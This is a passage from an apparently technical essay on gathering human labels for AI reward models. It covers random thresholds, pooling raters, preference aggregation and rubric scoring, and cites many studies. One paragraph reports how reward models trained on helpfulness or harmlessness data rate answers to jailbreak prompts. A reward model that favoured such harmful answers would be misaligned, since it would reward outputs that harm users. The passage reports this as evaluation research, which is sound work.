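If the threshold is always 0.5, answers with qualities of 0.6 and 0.7 both pass every time. With random thresholds, they pass 60% and 70% of the time. For an answer of quality q, the share of n labels that are passes has variance q(1 − q)/n, so the difference between the two shares has variance (0.24 + 0.21)/n. With 180 labels for each answer, the standard error of the difference is √(0.45/180), or 0.05, which is half the true difference. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 4,500 labels for each answer.

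Other ways of setting the thresholds need far fewer labels:

| Thresholds | Labels per answer for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Random from 0 to 1, drawn separately for each answer | 180 |
| Random from 0.5 to 1, drawn separately for each answer | 40 |
| Random from 0 to 1, with each draw applied to both answers | 36 |
| Five-point scale with equal steps, shifted randomly by up to half a step | 10 |

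Narrowing the range helps because every threshold falls near the answers, but any answer with quality below 0.5 would then always fail. Applying each threshold to both answers helps because the labels differ only when the threshold falls between 0.6 and 0.7. A pairwise choice similarly cancels out a rater's leniency. The five-point scale does best because the noise only has to cover one step, so randomness works better when added to a finer scale than when used in place of one.

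If the rater is perfectly consistent, developers who record the thresholds can do better than counting. An answer's quality must lie between the highest threshold it passed and the lowest it failed. With 180 random thresholds, that interval is only about 0.01 wide on average. Evenly spaced thresholds would narrow it further without any randomness, so the benefit comes from using different thresholds.

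*One-bit Distributed Sensing and Coding for Field Estimation in Sensor Networks* (Wang, Ishwar and Saligrama) makes the same point about networks of cheap sensors that each report one bit. If all the sensors use the same fixed rounding rule, the precision of that rule limits the network's accuracy, however many sensors it has. If their thresholds vary randomly, the mean squared error can keep falling in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of sensors.

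Uniform random thresholds also work well when raters are inconsistent. Suppose a rater's impression of the answer with a quality of 0.6 is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. The answer passes 50% of the time in one case and 70% in the other, or 60% overall, so the errors cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that this works for noise of any shape if the noise averages zero, stays within known limits and is independent between sensors. By contrast, estimating gaps from raters' natural inconsistency usually requires assuming a shape for the noise.

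### Recovering size from signs

Random thresholds can also recover the sizes of several unknown numbers at once. In one-bit compressive sensing, a device multiplies each unknown number by a known weight, adds the results and records only whether the total is positive. A noiseless pairwise choice has the same structure. Suppose a rater values each point of accuracy at 3 and each point of clarity at 4. If one answer is 2 points more accurate than another but 1 point less clear, its total advantage is 6 − 4 = 2, so the rater chooses it.

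If the rater cared twice as much about both qualities, the advantage would be 4 instead of 2, but the choice would be the same. Knudson, Saab and Ward (2016), in *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation*, note that signs alone give no information about the overall size of the unknown numbers, however many measurements there are. They therefore add a known shift before recording the sign. With a shift of −3, the total of 2 becomes negative, while 4 stays positive. This would mean asking the rater whether one answer is better by more than 3 units.

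They recover the size in two ways. One method adds a value known to be 1 to the list being estimated, and treats each random shift as the weight on that value. In the example, the list becomes 3, 4 and 1. Ordinary methods can recover the ratios between these values but not their size, so they might return, for example, 0.588, 0.784 and 0.196. Dividing by the last number restores 3 and 4.

The other method uses one fixed threshold and relies on randomness in the weights. If the weights are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the totals are also normal, with a standard deviation equal to the magnitude of the list, √(3² + 4²) = 5. About 84% of totals then fall below a threshold of 5. If both values in the list doubled, only 69% would. A fixed threshold is therefore enough to recover the magnitude when the things being measured vary in a known random way. To use this method,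 developers would have to know how the differences between the answers they show to raters are distributed.

Knudson and colleagues guarantee only that the first method's error falls in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of measurements, so halving the error could take 32 times as many measurements. In their simulations, however, doubling the number of measurements roughly halved the error of both methods.

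Labels with more than two values can have the same problem. In *Quantizing Heavy-tailed Data in Statistical Estimation*, Chen, Ng and Wang (2022) give an example in which a device records only which two whole numbers a weighted sum lies between, and every weight is 1 or −1. The device can never distinguish the values 1.1 and 0 from 1.2 and 0.1, because the sums always lie between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. Adding noise, called dither, before rounding removes the problem. In the estimation problems they study, rounding with dither increases the error by a constant factor but doesn't change how quickly the error shrinks with more data.

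### Choosing thresholds as labels arrive

Developers can use even fewer labels by choosing each threshold based on the previous labels. For an answer with a quality of 0.6, they could start with a threshold of 0.5, which the answer passes, then try 0.75, which it fails, then 0.625, which it also fails. Each label halves the remaining range, so seven labels narrow it to less than 0.01.

Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals*, extend this approach to lists of unknown numbers. They make a rough estimate from a small batch of one-bit measurements, then set the next thresholds to measure the remaining error. The error falls exponentially with the number of measurements, whereas with standard one-bit measurements it falls at best in inverse proportion to that number.

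This rapid improvement stops once the error is about as large as the noise in the measurements. If a rater answers each question correctly 80% of the time, the chance of seven correct answers in a row is 21%, and one early mistake sends the simple halving method to the wrong part of the range. Baraniuk and colleagues also designed a version that tolerates some reversed labels, but noise still limits how small the error can get.

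Choosing the threshold well still helps when raters are noisy. In the earlier calculation, a thumb with a threshold of 1.5 provided 0.011 units of Fisher information about answer D, whose quality is 6. A threshold of 6 would provide 0.25, about 23 times as much. But developers would first need a rough estimate of D's quality, and they would have to wait for one batch of labels before setting the thresholds for the next. Knudson and colleagues note a similar difficulty when many sensors measure at the same time.

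### Prices as thresholds

Developers can put a threshold in the question, although they can't set a rater's internal one. Economists do this in contingent valuation, which uses surveys to measure the value of things that people don't buy in a market. They ask whether a person would pay a stated price and assign different prices at random.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, economists working for the US government used this method in interviews with 3,656 adults. They described a program to prevent damage from a similar spill and asked people to vote for or against it. Each person saw one of five amounts for a one-time tax and one of two lists of the damage the program would prevent.

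| Tax | Votes for, shorter list | Votes for, longer list |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

The answers pass two basic tests of consistency. Support fell as the tax rose, and preventing more damage attracted more support at every price. The votes also show roughly how much people would pay on average, although nobody stated an amount. For the longer list, 57.7% would pay the first $15, 48.8% would pay the next $50, and so on. Adding up these steps gives

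0.577 × 15 + 0.488 × 50 + 0.380 × 70 + 0.346 × 130 + 0.281 × 170 = $152.

The economists' own estimate was $153, with a standard error of about $7. For the shorter list, it was $136, with a standard error of about $6. The $17 difference therefore has a standard error of about $9, so its size is uncertain even with thousands of respondents.

These averages are lower bounds, partly because the prices did not go high enough. More than a quarter of people still voted for the program at $435, and we can't tell from their votes how much more they would have paid. We can also learn only the average and spread of values in the group, since each person answered at a single price.

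A random price can also give people a reason to state their value honestly. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, a person bids for an item and then draws a random price. The person buys the item at that price unless it is above the bid. As with the subscription bids in *PRISM-X*, the best strategy is to bid the true value. Someone who values an item at $5 but bids $7 might have to pay $6, and someone who bids $3 might miss the chance to buy it for $4. The bid also gives an exact amount, while a yes-or-no answer shows only whether the value is above or below one price.

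Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness-to-Pay*, compared the two methods by offering water filters for sale to 1,265 households in northern Ghana. They randomly assigned about half the households to bid and offered the rest a filter at a fixed price of 2, 4 or 6 Ghanaian cedis. People took their bids seriously. Of the 272 who drew a price no higher than their bid, 269 bought the filter.

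Demand responded similarly to price under both methods, and the bids predicted who would accept a fixed price about as well as data from other fixed-price offers. But people accepted fixed prices more often than their bids implied. Berry and colleagues found that risk aversion explained much of this gap. They also cite laboratory studies in which people misunderstood the best strategy or changed their bids according to the range of prices they might draw. Random-price methods therefore seem more reliable for showing how demand changes with price than for finding the exact amount someone would pay.

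### Gambles with varying odds

The choices between gambles described earlier can work in the same way if developers vary the odds, because the probability then acts as a threshold. Suppose answers A, C and D have qualities of 1, 2.5 and 6, and a rater chooses between getting C for certain and a gamble that gives D with probability p and A otherwise. The gamble is worth 1 + 5p on average, so the rater should choose C when p is below 0.3 and the gamble when p is above 0.3.

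If developers draw p evenly from 0 to 1, the rater will choose C in 30% of cases, which is how far C lies along the range from A to D. For B, which has a quality of 2, the figure would be 20%.

This method sets A to 0 and D to 1, so it doesn't show how much the range from A to D matters compared with the range for another prompt. Dislike of risk would again distort the results: a rater who insists on at least a 50% chance of D would place C halfway between A and D instead of 30% of the way. Berry and colleagues' results suggest this concern is realistic. Raters might also be careless if they don't receive the answer they choose.

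### Raters with unknown scales

Randomness can also help developers decide between answers when they know almost nothing about how raters use a scale. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018), two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer would always give a better item a higher score than a worse one, but nothing else is known about either scale.

For example, suppose a lenient reviewer would give the worse item 7 and the better one 9, while a strict reviewer would give them 2 and 3. The better item scores higher, 9 to 2, if the lenient reviewer gets it, but lower, 3 to 7, if the strict reviewer does. Always choosing the item with the higher score is therefore right only half the time, the same as guessing.

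But the gap between the scores is 7 when the higher score is right and 4 when it is wrong. This pattern holds whenever the higher score is right under only one assignment. Giving the better item to the lenient reviewer raises that reviewer's score and lowers the strict reviewer's, so the gap widens.

The difficulty is knowing which gaps count as large. A fixed rule that trusted only gaps above 5 would work in this example but could fail for reviewers with other scales. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule does better than guessing for every possible pair of scales. Their solution is to choose the item with the higher score with probability

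(1 + w(g)) / 2,

where g is the gap and w is any function that increases with the gap but stays below 1, such as g / (1 + g). This is equivalent to drawing a random threshold for the gap, trusting the scores if the gap exceeds it, and otherwise tossing a coin.

In the example, the rule is right 94% of the time when the gap is 7 and 10% of the time when it is 4, or 51.9% overall. Wang and Shah prove that the rule beats guessing for every pair of scales. They relate it to the mathematician Cover's strategy for guessing which of two unknown numbers is larger after seeing only one of them. The player draws a random number and guesses that the visible number is larger if it exceeds the random one. The guess is always right if the random number falls between the two, and right half the time otherwise.

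The theorem shows that scores from unknown scales can be useful for more than their order, contrary to common belief. Its practical value is more doubtful, since the advantage in the example is less than 2 percentage points and can be much smaller. The randomness only prevents the rule from failing completely for some pair of scales, and adds no information about the items. Developers who know something about how their raters use the scale may therefore do better with a fixed rule. Wang and Shah had careful reviewing in mind, and they note that people doing quick paid tasks may give scores that contradict their own rankings.

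### What can go wrong

To recover the sizes of differences, developers must know how the thresholds vary. Suppose they believe the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, when low ones are actually more common and the chance of passing is the square root of the quality. Answers with qualities of 0.6 and 0.7 would then pass 77.5% and 83.7% of the time. The developers would rank the answers correctly but estimate the difference as 0.06 instead of 0.10. Eielsen, Leth and Fleming, in *Reducing the Error of an Averaged Quantiser*, similarly require the type of noise distribution and the step size to be known.

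The thresholds must also cover every quality that developers want to measure. Thrampoulidis and Rawat (2018) show in *The Generalized Lasso for Sub-gaussian Measurements with Dithered Quantization* that thresholds drawn uniformly from −T to T give the correct average only for values in that range. Any value above T looks the same as T. A wider range avoids this but makes the labels noisier. Thrampoulidis and Rawat widen the range slowly as they collect more measurements, which keeps the error of their one-bit method within a logarithmic factor of the error from exact measurements.

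The thresholds for repeated labels of the same answer should be independent. If one random threshold applied to all 180 labels from a consistent rater, the labels would all be the same and provide no more information than a single label. Even a small correlation between labels limits how precise the estimate can be. If the labels for the answer with a quality of 0.6 have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the standard error of its share can't fall below about 0.15, however many labels developers collect.

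Developers also seldom have many labels for the same answer, so a reward model would have to pool labels from similar answers. Wang and colleagues analyze a comparable problem, in which sensors at different places measure a quantity that changes gradually along a line. Averaging readings from nearby sensors reduces noise but blurs real differences between places. With the best compromise, using eight times as many sensors reduces the guaranteed bound on the mean squared error by a factor of four, rather than the factor of eight possible if the quantity were the same everywhere. A reward model also has to learn which answers are similar in quality.

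Noise added after the rater has chosen a label can't recover lost distinctions, by the data-processing inequality. If the threshold is fixed at 0.5, reversing 10% of labels at random lowers both answers' shares from 100% to 90%, so the answers remain indistinguishable. If the thresholds are random, the same reversals reduce the difference between the shares from 10 percentage points to 8. Developers who know the reversal rate can correct for this, but they need about 290 labels for each answer instead of 180.

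None of these studies tested random thresholds on ratings of AI answers, so it is uncertain how well raters would apply them. Developers could measure the quality of a set of reference answers, then ask raters whether an answer is better than a reference chosen at random from that set. They could also ask whether an answer deserves more than a randomly chosen mark, such as 65 out of 100. But a rater who could judge that accurately could probably give the answer a mark directly, and that one mark would replace many yes-or-no labels. Random thresholds are most promising where people find answering a yes-or-no question much easier than giving a number, or do it more honestly.

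## When does pooling many raters recover lost distinctions?

Pooling recovers lost distinctions when raters share an underlying judgment and their errors are independent. It doesn't correct errors that raters have in common. When people want different things, a pooled vote shows which answer more people prefer, but not which one benefits people more on average.

In the four-answer example, one rater gave both B and C a thumbs-up. Suppose many users rate them instead, and their thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Then 50% approve of B and 69% approve of C, so the votes separate the two answers. Differences between users have the same effect here as random thresholds, and the same limits. Only about one user in 30,000 would reject D, so even with a large pool we would learn little about how far ahead D is.

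### Errors that raters share

Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error, and ρ the correlation between two raters' errors on the same answer. The average of n raters then has an error variance of

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n].

The second part shrinks as n grows, but the first part does not. If ρ is zero, 100 raters reduce the standard error to a tenth of σ. If ρ is 0.1, no number of raters can reduce it below about a third of σ. This table shows how many independent raters would give the same precision:

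| Raters in the pool | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 |

A bias that affects everyone, such as a shared liking for flattery, doesn't average out. Agreement between raters won't reveal this bias, because it can make them agree more.

Errors can also be linked across answers, since a harsh rater gives low marks to everything. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated how many raters per item an evaluation needs to detect a difference reliably. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item by one measure rose from 40 to 100 once the researchers modeled each rater's habits across items. Giving each batch of items its own raters also increased the variance, because some batches get harsher raters than others.

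### What a 60% majority means

Suppose each user votes once between answers X and Y, and 60% choose X. At least three different populations would produce that result:

| Population | Average advantage of X |
|---|---|
| Everyone slightly prefers X, and chooses it 60% of the time | 0.41 |
| 60% gain 2 units from X, and 40% lose 5 | −0.8 |
| 20% gain 1 unit from X, and the rest don't care and pick at random | 0.2 |

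In the second population, Y is better on average even though it loses the vote. A million votes would give a more precise estimate of the 60% but would not show which population cast them.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what such votes cannot determine. They score a vote for X as 1 and a vote for Y as −1, and let m be the average score one person would give over many votes. The population then has three unknowns: μ, the average of m; τ, the variance of m between people; and α, the share of responses with no real preference behind them. Anonymous single votes determine only μ, which is 0.2 here, so α could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.96 − α.

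Asking the same people twice reveals τ. Two different people disagree 48% of the time in all three populations. In the first, people also contradict themselves 48% of the time, so the disagreement is all noise, while in the second they never do. In general, the gap between the rate at which different people disagree and the rate at which people contradict themselves is τ/2. Letting people say they have no preference reveals α, which is 0.8 in the third population.

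In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tried to tell whether raters disagreed because of noise, lasting differences in preference or a lack of any preference. Single votes did little better than guessing, and only repeated questions together with a "no preference" option reliably identified all three causes. But neither method measures how much people care. Repeated votes would show that 40% firmly prefer Y, but not that they lose 5 units from X.

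### Many votes from each person

Repeated votes can measure the strength of a preference if each person is inconsistent in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) studied how many times each person must compare the same two AI models on the same task before developers can rank the models by average benefit.

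If someone votes d times and chooses X in W of them, one of their methods estimates that person's gap as

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

The method estimates a gap of 2.28 for someone who chooses X five times out of five, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry estimate would be infinite. It averages these estimates over many people. When the true gap is 1, the average is 0.93 with five votes per person and 0.99 with ten.

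Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of votes needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit that developers want to detect. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of votes. A more obvious method, which limits each person's estimate to the possible range before averaging, can need four times as many votes each time Δ is halved. They also prove that no method can improve on logarithmic growth.

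The number of votes needed from each person can still be large when some people have strong preferences. Suppose the 60% who gain 2 units from X and the 40% who lose 5 now choose with Bradley-Terry noise. X's true average advantage is −0.8, but X wins 53% of single votes. With five votes per person and unlimited people, the estimated average advantage is 0.08, which still has the wrong sign. The estimate is −0.02 with ten votes per person and −0.20 with 20.

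Few people would answer the same question 20 times, and those who remembered their earlier choices would not give independent answers. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes covered different prompts.

### Borda count and hidden differences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard reward-model training ranks answers by Borda count, which here is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers.

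Borda count effectively replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking of all the answers. This limits the influence of strong preferences, since an answer someone desperately needs can rank no higher than the 100th percentile. For example, a chatbot for college applicants might mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather see something else, training removes the information, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the grant.

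Pooling recovers the correct order of averages if people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to another and follow the same distribution for every answer. Departures in favor of one answer are then as likely as equally large departures in favor of the other, so most people prefer the answer with the higher average. The example with a 60% majority for X doesn't meet this condition because the losses are larger than the gains. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no fixed rule can always recover the order of averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

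They warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the result.

Hidden differences can also come from the instructions raters receive. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the combined one 25%.

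They then trained a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Judging answers by the bottom of that range cut the figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A reward model can therefore detect some hidden disagreement from pooled comparisons, even though it can't recover average utility in general.

### How much pooling can lose

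In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculated the worst-case loss when users disagree. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by β, so a higher β means more consistent choices. If people choose their worst possible answer over their best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

With one vote per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion (the best achievable average utility divided by the one achieved) below

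(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens. Increasing a gap from 0 to 1 raises the better answer's chance of winning by 49 percentage points, but at the curve's initial slope it would rise by 115. Each unit of a small gap can therefore count 2.34 times as much as each unit of the largest gap.

For example, suppose 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others. Yet votes on every pair of answers split almost exactly 50–50, so no method can find the special answer except by guessing.

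Gölz and colleagues compared standard training with Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning skips the reward model and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. For a β of 4.6, their formulas give these worst-case distortions:

| Method | Training can move the model freely | Model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one vote per user | 2.34 | 2.34 |
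| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Standard training (RLHF or DPO) | between 2.34 and 5.5 | can grow exponentially with β |

### Which pairs people compare

The exponential loss depends on which pairs of answers people see. Suppose 96% of users value answer P at 0.22, Q at 0 and R at 1, while the other 4% value Q at 1 and both P and R at 0. P's average value is about five times Q's, and P wins 70% of direct comparisons between them. But P wins only 4.6% of its comparisons with R, while Q wins 4.9% of its own because its few supporters nearly always choose it over R.

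If almost every comparison includes R, the reward model learns to score Q above P. This would do no harm if training could move the model to R, the best answer. But if the starting model almost never produces R, and training must stay close to it, the trained model will mostly give Q. Gölz and colleagues also show that standard training's loss has no upper limit when developers can pair answers however they like. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both cases.

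Oko, Ulichney and colleagues give a more favorable account of standard training in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model produces. When the two match and developers limit extreme rewards, the worst-case loss grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best possible method. This is a good reason to collect comparisons of the starting model's own answers.

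Leaderboards have a similar problem. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and that its ranking could be very sensitive to this choice.

### Guarantees for groups

Even the best possible average can leave some groups worse off. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to systems that know something about each user, such as their settings or saved instructions. Developers list the groups in advance, and each user may belong to several. The method uses one vote per user to learn which mix of answers to give each combination of groups.

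With enough votes, every listed group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If that share is 1%, the total needed is therefore about ten times what it would be at 10%. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite answer, and the model can give that answer freely, the group's distortion approaches 1.

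Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one vote per person and measured the results for six groups, including groups defined by age and coffee expertise. The highest distortion in any group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving the four coffees equally often, without any training, gave 1.12. Ordinary Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

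The coffee result shows that the harm to groups can occur with real tastes, but not how large it would be for AI answers. The researchers also chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, which may have made the differences larger than usual.

### Learning how to pool

Averaging may not be the best way to combine raters' answers. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on a scale from −5 to 5, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. The researchers used the answers of up to 20 people to predict how the answers of the other 19 were distributed.

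They compared two methods. Regularized averaging moves the share of the sample that gave each answer toward the typical share across all questions, which reduces the effect of chance in small samples. The other method trains a small neural network on questions for which it has everyone's answers. With binary answers, the network needed about 17 people to do as well as averaging did with 18. With five-point answers it needed about ten, or 44% fewer, and with 11-point answers it needed 54% fewer.

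This is because averaging uses only a binarized form of each answer. To estimate the share of people who would answer 1 or lower, it counts how many in the sample did so. An answer of −5 counts the same as an answer of 1, although the −5 may be better evidence that other people will also answer low. The network can use that difference, and it can learn that one person is usually harsher than the rest. Binary answers contain no finer information for averaging to discard.

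These percentages compare two methods on the same scale, so they don't show how many binary answers an 11-point answer is worth. In a test closer to reward-model training, the methods predicted only how the other group split between positive and negative answers. The network then needed 29% fewer people when they answered on a five-point scale and 36% fewer when they answered on an 11-point scale.

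Kagrecha and colleagues derived their binary and five-point answers from 11-point ones instead of asking people to use those scales. For the binary scale, they turned each 0 into a positive or negative answer at random. For the five-point scale, they turned a −3 into the lowest label 20% of the time and the next label 80%. People given only two options might place their threshold somewhere other than zero, or answer more consistently. The random steps also added noise that real coarse answers might not have.

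The savings also depend on having training data. Kagrecha and colleagues describe a project with 10,000 questions, in which averaging needs 20 five-point answers per question, or 200,000 in total. The network needs 14 per question, plus 20 on each of 1,000 training questions, or 160,000. This reduces the saving from 29% to 20%. The calculation also assumes that the same people answer every question, whereas preference datasets typically have fewer than six raters per item, and different raters label different items.

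### One fine label or several coarse ones

With a fixed budget, developers may have to choose between one five-point rating and thumbs-up-or-down ratings from several people. Suppose raters' errors are independent and normal, and all raters use the same thresholds. The five-point scale uses the best thresholds from Max's calculations, measured in standard deviations of the raters' errors, and the thumbs rating has its threshold in the middle. In this table, an exact numerical rating would provide 1 unit of Fisher information.

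| Answer's distance from the middle | One thumb | One five-point rating | Thumbs needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.13 | 0.55 | 4.2 |

If three thumbs-up-or-down ratings cost as much as one five-point rating, the thumbs ratings are better for answers near the threshold and worse for very good or very bad ones. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) notes that when raters make no errors but have random thresholds, one rater with k labels supplies as many thresholds as k − 1 raters with two labels. A five-point rating is then worth four thumbs ratings. When raters' errors are correlated, each additional rater contributes less, which favors the finer label.

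Coarse labels can also do better than fine ones when developers combine the fine ones badly. *When Less Is More* (2025) found in simulations that binary comparisons led to the correct ranking faster than graded ones, especially when the grades were noisy. Reducing a grade to a win or loss can't add information, so the advantage must come from the method, which added up the results. A method that gave noisy grades less weight could do at least as well with grades as with binary comparisons.

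Developers must also choose between collecting additional labels for the same answers and labeling new ones. For comparing whole systems, new answers are usually better. Suppose the quality of a system's answers has a variance of 1, and the error in each label also has a variance of 1. With 1,000 labels, rating 1,000 answers once each gives the system's average a standard error of 0.045, while rating 500 answers twice each gives 0.055. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in evaluations of translation systems, where rating documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

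But if each person rates a question only once, researchers can't tell noise from lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting most votes once and asking the same people again about a smaller set of questions.

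## Does a checklist give a finer signal than a single score?

A checklist can distinguish between more answers than a single score, but developers usually add up its items, which discards much of the extra detail. Combining the items differently, or scoring each one more finely, can recover some of it, but no scoring method can measure a quality that the checklist leaves out.

Judging one criterion at a time reveals more about that criterion than an overall verdict does. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains, a difference on one criterion has only a diluted effect on an overall verdict, and differences on other criteria can cancel or reverse that effect. Suppose accuracy makes up a fifth of the overall impression, and one answer is 2 units more accurate than another. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula would pick the more accurate answer 88% of the time when comparing only accuracy,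 but 60% of the time when comparing the answers overall, even if they were equal in every other way.

### Totals and patterns

Five yes-or-no criteria can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns. If the criteria have equal weights, those patterns produce only six totals, from 0 to 5. Ten patterns add up to 2, and another ten add up to 3. An answer that is accurate and safe but fails on clarity, tone and length therefore gets the same reward as a clear, polite answer that is wrong, unsafe and too long. If each criterion is independently met half the time, the pattern carries 5 bits and the total carries about 2.2, slightly less than the 2.3-bit maximum for a five-point rating.

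Unequal weights separate more patterns than equal weights do. The rubric from the first section, with weights of 3, 2 and −1, has seven possible rewards for its eight patterns. With five criteria, weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would give each of the 32 patterns its own total. But the criterion with a weight of 16 would then outweigh the other four combined, whether or not anyone thinks it is that important.

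A criterion adds no detail if every answer passes it, or if its verdict always matches that of another criterion, in which case it only doubles the other's weight. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that across four datasets and three language models, 52–81% of criteria gave the same verdict to every answer in a group of AI answers to the same prompt. If six of ten criteria do this, the other four can produce at most 16 patterns of verdicts and, with equal weights, five totals.

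Criteria can also overlap without being identical. Suppose five criteria require an answer to mention at least one side effect of a drug, at least two, and so on up to five. An answer that passes a harder criterion also passes all the easier ones, so only six of the 32 pass/fail patterns can occur. The checklist is then a six-point scale, and adding up the verdicts loses no information. A checklist records more than a scale only when its criteria measure different things, which is also when adding up the verdicts loses the most information.

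### Ties in training

Ties are a particular problem in GRPO because it normalizes rewards within each group of answers to a prompt. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) dropped prompts with fewer than four criteria because short rubrics separate answers poorly.

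Extra criteria can help distinguish answers that a single test would score the same. If each answer has a 95% chance of passing a single yes-or-no test, all eight answers in a group will pass it 66% of the time. With five independent tests that are equally easy, all eight will get the same total only 13% of the time.

Researchers have found similar rates of ties in real training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found identical rewards in 63–66% of groups when it merged each rubric into a single requirement. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained AI systems to answer questions by searching for information, rewarding correct final answers. They then added comparisons of how well each system had searched, which gave different rewards to answers in 32–42% of the groups that had tied on the final answer. An AI judge accepted 61.1% of the answers from a model with 8 billion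 parameters, up from 56.9% with ordinary GRPO.

Breaking a tie helps only if the difference is real, because GRPO's normalization can make a tiny lead count as much as a large one. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) reports that rubric scores were above zero for 94% of 770 attempts at biology tasks, so they provided a signal far more often than strict pass-or-fail grading. But the scores correlated at only 0.36 with how often a system solved the task, and the paper warns against treating moderate score differences as real differences in quality.

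### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory offers another way to combine yes-or-no verdicts. It treats each criterion like a test question and asks what level of quality would best explain the whole pattern of passes and failures. In the two-parameter version, an answer of quality z passes a criterion with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(z − b)).

The difficulty, b, is the quality at which half of answers pass. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. If a is 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, with the criterion's difficulty in place of a rival answer's quality.

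The Fisher information that one verdict provides about quality is a²P(1 − P). It is highest when z equals b, because the verdict is then hardest to predict. At that point, a criterion with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information, and one with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25. For an answer 2 units above the threshold, the figures are 0.07 and 0.10. A sharp criterion therefore provides more information than a blunt one about answers near its threshold, but less about answers far from it.

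To see how this changes a reward, suppose a medical rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right drug | −1 | 1 |
| Gives the right dose | 0 | 1 |
| Warns about a rare interaction | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a checklist gives equal weight to naming the drug, giving the correct dose, and warning about the interaction. An answer that gets only the dose wrong and an answer that omits only the warning both score two out of three.

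To estimate quality instead, assume that before seeing any verdicts, quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable quality is then the z that satisfies

P₁ + P₂ + 2P₃ + z = the total discrimination of the criteria passed.

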